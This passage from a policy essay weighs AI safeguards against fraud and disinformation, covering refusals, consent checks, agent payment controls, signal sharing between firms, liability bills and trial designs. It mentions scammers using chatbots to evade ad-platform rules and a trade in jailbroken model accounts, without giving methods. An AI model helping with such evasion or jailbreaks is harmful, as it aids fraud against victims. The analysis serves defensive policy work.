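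The campaign still seems to have failed. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and the most popular meme on one art website had 108 views. The user said that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. These removals therefore seem to have hurt the campaign more than the refusal did, although dull material from unknown accounts might have failed anyway.

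Some operators evidently prefer the restricted models. The people behind the two Chinese campaigns about US technology used VPNs to reach ChatGPT when they could have used a Chinese model. OpenAI doesn't know why. If the only reason is that ChatGPT writes more natural English, bans would make the posts a little clumsier.

Labelling AI-generated messages is a gentler alternative to refusing to write them, but it may not make them less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved opinions by almost ten points, whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. That makes sense, since the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote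 it.

### What American courts allow

Penalties influence people who have a reputation to protect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit their legal and reputational risks. A foreign operative behind a fake account faces much less of either risk.

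The First Amendment limits when US law can penalize even domestic creators of disinformation. More than half of the states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. But federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's election-deepfake laws, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* explains. The courts reasoned that the laws were broad enough to discourage protected parody and satire. Similarly broad laws in other states could face the same challenge.

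Of Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases, four were financial scams, and 39 of the other 74 weren't deceptive. A ban on all AI-generated political media would therefore have caught more honest uses than deceptive ones. A narrower ban needs someone to decide which videos are deceptive, and in politics people disagree about that in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI adds that defining "false" or "misleading" objectively and apolitically is extraordinarily difficult.

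The blocked laws regulated people who distribute deepfakes, so they were demand-side measures. A law that forced AI companies to refuse requests for political deepfakes would be supply-side, but it would probably meet a similar objection. It would stop satirists from making their videos, and a model has even less context than a court for distinguishing satire from deception. The First Amendment restricts governments, so companies remain free to refuse such requests.

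Legislators have more freedom to act where the harm doesn't depend on a political judgement. Nearly every state bans sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove them when someone reports them. Fraud is also easier to punish, because a court can ask whether the speaker lied to get someone's money. For political deception, rules about conduct may be safer than rules about content. The fine over the fake Biden robocalls, for example, was for faking the caller's number.

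## What should safeguards in models be asked to do?

A model can refuse 99% of fraudulent requests and still prevent very little fraud, if the people it refuses can get the same help elsewhere or never really needed it. Four questions give a better idea of what a proposed safeguard would achieve:

1. Is generating the content the scarce step, or does something else hold offenders back?
2. Can the model or its developer recognise the misuse?
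3. How soon will an unrestricted substitute do the job just as well?
4. What do honest users lose?

A bad answer to any of the first three questions can make a safeguard weak. Suppose AI adds $1 million to the losses from one kind of scam, and nine in ten of the scammers have a good substitute for the model. Even a filter that caught all the scammers' requests would prevent only $100,000 of those losses. Whether that is enough depends on how much the filter hinders honest users, as in Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

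| Safeguard | Is generation scarce? | Can anyone recognise the misuse? | Is there a substitute? | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to write scam emails | No | Rarely, from one email | Yes, already | High |
| Consent checks for cloning a named person's voice | Sometimes | Yes, by asking the speaker | Yes, but it may take more skill | Low, with some exceptions |
| Limits on bulk review writing | No | Yes, from the quantity | Yes, already | Very low |
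| Checks on agents that open accounts or move money | No, but the agent acts on steps that are scarce | Partly, from the pattern of actions | Soon | Low for a confirmation, high for a refusal |

Refusing to write scam emails does badly on every question. A model can still refuse obvious cases, such as an email that poses as a named bank, because few honest users ask for one. But Michael Flossman of OpenAI told Scripps News that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case it disrupted, so refusals can't take much away from scammers.

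Safeguards would be more useful if they refused help with the steps that are hard for scammers to replace. In a case OpenAI described in 2025, investment scammers probably based in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with advertisements, hide their location and avoid social networks' restrictions. They also asked it to check their ads against a platform's rules. An honest advertiser might want that check, but would seldom need to hide their location too. Refusing requests that combine the two makes it harder for scammers to get an advertisement approved, and approval is much harder to get than well-written text.

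Whether voice cloning services should require a consent check is harder to decide. Anyone can download cloning software, so a check won't stop a determined gang, but it can stop someone who acts on impulse and tries the first website they find. The check takes honest users less than a minute, so it could be worth having even if it prevents only a small share of fake emergency calls.

A limit on bulk reviews is similarly easy to add but probably does less, because sellers lack real purchases and believable accounts, not text. The developer could do more by reporting suspicious requests to the marketplace. If an account asks for 500 reviews of the same kettle, for example, the marketplace can check that kettle's ratings.

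Safeguards should focus most on agents. Offenders have the most trouble with accounts and payments, so an agent that opened a hundred accounts overnight could make mule accounts cheaper. A developer could let an agent open an account in its user's own verified name but stop it from opening ten in other names. For payments, the agent could ask its user to confirm each new recipient. Offenders will be able to run open-weight agents without these limits, so banks would still need their own checks.

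Victims may soon have agents too. In Squire's simulation, the buyers who paid 61% of the time were language models. A safeguard in the victim's agent can still work if the scammer switches to another model, because the scammer doesn't choose which model reads the message.

### What a four-month lead can buy

In time, an unrestricted model will match almost any restricted one. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between targeting the frontier, which is the best models at any moment, and targeting a fixed level of capability. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so only a few companies can reach it. But once someone has reached a given level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A rule meant to keep that level from offenders would have to cover more and more people and computers, becoming more invasive and less effective over time.

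Toner suggests treating the gap between the best restricted models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what offenders will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen it by slightly delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping the newest models private, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

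Toner's examples are hacking and biological weapons, but for most written fraud the buffer has already run out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in late 2024, scores 129. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The index doesn't measure skill at fraud, but a scammer who was happy with ChatGPT in 2024 can probably download an open-weight model that works at least as well.

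Safeguards can still delay the misuse of any abilities that only the newest models have, such as running a months-long investment scam without staff, until open-weight models catch up. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking and about seven in understanding photos of furniture assembly. Nobody seems to have measured it for fraud. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public more capable, which would shorten the delay.

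A four-month buffer is long enough to switch on an existing system against scams, but not to pass a law and then build one. The UK published the final rules of its bank refund duty ten months before the duty began, even though a voluntary code had already prepared many of the banks. Even the regulator's possible new guidance on careless customers will take about five months from consultation to decision. Meta staff, by contrast, thought they could introduce advertiser verification in any country within six weeks.

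Most of the work therefore has to start before the capability appears. AI companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons. They could run similar trials for fraud and give banks and platforms the results before release. If a new model could imitate a real person throughout a live video call, for example, banks would need to test whether it could pass their checks on new customers and have another check ready. Regulators would need to know which payments their rules leave out, such as transfers abroad, which the UK's duty doesn't cover.

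A short delay can still be valuable. Suppose a new kind of scam would cost victims $50 million a month, and restrictions hold it off completely for four months. The delay saves a one-time $200 million. A payment control that stops a tenth of the losses saves $5 million a month, so it takes 40 months to save as much. But the delay ends whether or not anyone has used the time, while the payment control keeps working until scammers adapt.

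### Telling the bank and the platform

An AI company sees how scammers work but usually not who paid them, while a bank sees the payment, sometimes early. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) reports a FinCEN analysis that found that victims of cryptocurrency investment scams often show signs of the fraud before they transfer the cryptocurrency. The best signal may be what a customer does with their savings before that transfer. A bank that also knew which fake trading site was active that week could ask the customer a much better question.

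Companies have begun to build channels for sharing this kind of information. The Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit that Google helped to found, pools signals of fraud such as suspicious web addresses. If a bank reports a fraudulent site, an advertising platform can check for it before running an ad. The exchange grew from 380 million signals in September 2025 to 1.2 billion in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

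In March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and seven other companies signed an accord on sharing information about scams. Courington (2026) announced Google's participation in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*. The signatories will contribute to the Global Signal Exchange and draw from it, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. No bank signed the accord, which Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes as voluntary. Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates “Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud”* (2026) found it light on technical detail. The accord is a reasonable start, but a signatory that shares very little apparently faces no penalty.

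AI companies could also warn each other about scam networks, since a network that loses access to one model may move to another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to detect competitors who train models on their outputs. They have a stronger commercial reason to share information about copying than about scams, but they could use the same arrangement for both.

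Sharing can reduce mistakes as well as catch more offenders. Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, and scammers run 10,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. That makes 9,000 scammers and about 100,000 honest people, so banning everyone it flags would hit eleven honest users for every scammer. If the company acted only when a messaging service's detector, with the same error rates, had flagged the same person, it would catch 8,100 scammers and about 100 honest people. (This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. An honest exporter who messages strangers in six languages might worry both.)

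The companies can do this by matching phone numbers, web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, which reveals much less than exchanging whole conversations. But scammers paste their targets' messages into chatbots, so a phone number in a scammer's account may belong to a victim. A platform that blocked every number it received would cut off some victims. A human reviewer could separate victims' numbers from scammers' numbers, and the platform could then warn the victims.

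Legal risk also discourages sharing. PPC Land notes that it's unclear who is responsible if a shared signal leads to a wrongful takedown, and that data laws can prevent a European bank's records from leaving the EU. In a survey of 37 anti-fraud data platforms, 91% of leaders called cross-border sharing essential, but most of the platforms remained domestic. A bank's records of its alerts may also become evidence of what it knew before it released a suspicious payment, according to Gilfix and Gicqueau's *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*. A warning from an AI company could presumably be used in the same way, so a cautious bank might prefer not to receive it.

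The Global Signal Exchange now lets members report back automatically on whether a signal was correct. This feedback matters more than another billion signals would. Without it, a wrongly listed shop could stay on the list for months while everyone involved counted the listing as a success.

### Checking a suspicious message

Helping people check messages does well on the four questions, because it doesn't restrict anyone and scammers can't avoid it by changing models. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had helped people correctly identify every scam operation in its October 2025 report. When one of the company's investigators gave ChatGPT a screenshot of a text from a fake TikTok recruiter, it correctly identified the text as a scam. OpenAI has also worked with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance on Scam.org, which offers scam checks and reporting in more than 50 languages, according to Enterprise AI World's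 *Scamnetic Joins Global Anti-Scam Alliance as a Founding Cybersecurity Partner*.

When a model tells someone that a scam message looks fine, the mistake can cost that person money. If people check 1,000 messages, 300 of them are scams and the model misses 5% of those, then 15 people get this wrong answer, and some of them may have been about to ignore the message. A good answer would therefore include what the model can't verify and a suggestion to call the bank on the number printed on the card.

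The model could also help with reporting. Preliminary research cited by PPC Land found that 71% of people who experienced a scam didn't try to report it, and in Gallup's survey many non-reporters said one factor was not knowing where to go. A chatbot can tell them in a sentence. It shouldn't report the scam without asking the user, because people would stop showing it embarrassing messages, which are common in romance scams.

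### Who should pay for a deepfake scam?

Developers would have a stronger reason to do all this if they owed victims money. In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose sharing liability between the people who make a deepfake, the developers of the software used to make it and the social media platforms that carry the deepfake. Developers would be liable for negligence if they failed to take due care over safety, for example by not testing how people could misuse their software. Developers and platforms would also need a licence before deploying the software.

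One of the paper's examples shows how hard it would be to divide liability. In June 2024, scammers took $50,000 in two hours with a deepfake of Elon Musk on a YouTube livestream. They had also rebranded popular channels to look like Tesla's, and used a QR code to move viewers away from YouTube and its moderators. They then passed the cryptocurrency through several wallets. A court would have to decide how much of the loss the deepfake caused, and the person most at fault in such cases will often be anonymous and abroad. Lui and Miglionico accept that apportioning blame would be difficult, that victims would struggle to prove which step caused their loss, and that the rules could place a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

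They also argue that makers of deepfake software would be liable to scam victims under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. That seems doubtful. The directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but its preamble excludes purely financial losses, which are what most scam victims suffer. Victims would also have to show that the software was defective, which would be difficult if it swapped faces as designed.

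The main alternative comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". In the interview with Hendrix, Schiffrin says that this is Facebook, because it distributes the ads, earns money from them and can stop them. Marwick adds that it is often too late to intervene once a victim is sending money. Their argument is persuasive for advertisements, but it doesn't help with a case like that of Arup, a British engineering company whose Hong Kong office lost $25 million after a deepfake video conference that involved no social media platform.

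Winters (2026) argues in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to the US Senate for the Consumer Federation of America, that AI companies should also be held accountable. Winters compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning, and says losses have "exploded" since generative AI reached the market. The figures in the testimony don't really support this. Losses reported to the FBI were $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They rose by 97%, 81% and 67% over successive two-year periods, so the fastest growth came before ChatGPT existed. Losses might have grown more slowly without AI, but a court would want better evidence before holding developers liable for the increase.

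The party that can prevent a scam at the lowest cost probably differs from one scam to another. A voice-cloning company can ask for consent at almost no cost, so it seems fair to make it liable if it doesn't. The developer of a general chatbot can't tell a scam email from a sales email, so making it liable would mostly lead it to refuse sales emails. A bank or platform can do more to stop those scams. Simplicity also matters, because few people would sue a software developer over the £670 that an average British purchase scam costs. The UK's refund duty requires no trial and splits the cost equally between two banks.

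Several American bills would change the current position:

| Bill | Who would be affected | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and users of AI products | Make developers liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care over design |
| Deepfake Liability Act | Online platforms | Make legal immunity depend on working to prevent and remove deepfakes |
| NO FAKES Act of 2026 | People who misuse a digital replica | Give everyone the right to authorise copies of their voice or likeness |
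| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Impersonators | Ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Fraudsters | Increase penalties for financial crimes that use AI |

The AI LEAD Act goes furthest towards developer liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that people who intentionally misuse a product could be liable as if they had developed it. That is fair but adds little when nobody can find the people responsible. The Deepfake Liability Act fits the argument about platforms better. Deseret News (2025) reports that it also clarifies that AI-generated content isn't automatically covered by Section 230, the law that protects American websites from liability for what their users post. The last two bills in the table raise the expected penalty for offenders, who already risk prison for fraud. In August, Steptoe (2026),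 a law firm that tracks these proposals, still listed the AI Fraud Accountability Act as introduced, and none of the five bills appears to have become law.

### Better measures than refusal rates

Whoever is liable, someone will have to judge whether a safeguard works. A refusal rate can rise from 10% to 90% with little effect on offenders. In the invented example of an AI-run email scam, the scammer spent $2,400 and ten people paid, so each success cost $240. A guardrail that tripled the cost of a conversation raised that to $320, but the scammer still kept $1,000 from each victim.

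Cost per successful scam is therefore a better measure, and a lab can estimate part of it before release. Testers could run a simulated scam like Squire's with the safeguard on, with it off, and with the best open-weight model, and record the money and working hours each success takes. If a success costs $245 with the open-weight model and $240 with the lab's own model when the safeguard is off, the safeguard can add at most $5 per success for a scammer willing to switch.

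Prices in criminal markets provide a check on those tests. Besides the image prices that Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking, researchers could compare the price of jailbroken access with that of an ordinary subscription. If a $20 account sells for $200 once someone has jailbroken it, the safeguard is raising the price buyers pay. Researchers would have to buy some of the accounts to check that they work, because many offers are scams.

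Neither measure shows whether people lose less money. For that, the safeguard has to reach some people before others.

### A study for a lab, a bank and a platform

Suppose an AI lab wants to know whether to send banks the account numbers and wallet addresses it finds in banned scammers' conversations. It could recruit a messaging platform and 20 banks, then connect five banks each quarter in random order. The banks probably couldn't all connect at once anyway, so few customers would wait longer because of the experiment.

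Each participant would contribute the data that only it has. The lab would record which networks it banned and when. The platform would report whether the networks' phone numbers were still being used to message people three months later, and the banks would report how much their customers lost and the date of each payment. A university or regulator could match the records using coded identifiers and publish only totals. Whoever does the matching would need to keep collecting reports for well over a year, since victims of investment scams can take that long to realise they have been defrauded.

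The basic calculation compares two changes:

effect = (change in losses at connected banks) − (change in losses at banks still waiting)

Suppose losses fall from $10 million to $8 million at the connected banks and from $10 million to $9.5 million at the banks still waiting to connect. Connecting appears to save $1.5 million. But suppose $0.5 million of the waiting banks' losses came from scams that moved there from the connected banks. Without any connections, losses would have fallen to $9 million in each group, or $18 million in total. Actual losses were $17.5 million, so the true saving is $0.5 million, a third of the estimate.

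The researchers could test whether scams move to unconnected banks by connecting a quarter of the banks in some countries and three-quarters in others. If the banks still waiting do worse where more of their competitors are connected, scams are probably moving to them. The researchers should count victims as well as money, because one customer who loses $2 million could hide the effect on a thousand others.

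The lab could test a restriction on its own model in much the same way, for example by introducing the confirmation step for agents to randomly chosen groups of users. Accounts that seem to belong to the same network would have to go in the same group, or a scammer could switch to an account without the check. The lab would then send coded identifiers from suspected scam accounts in both groups to the platform and the banks, which could see whether the restricted scammers reached fewer people and took less money. Scammers' use of other models wouldn't invalidate the result, because the banks' records would still include any victims they reached that way.
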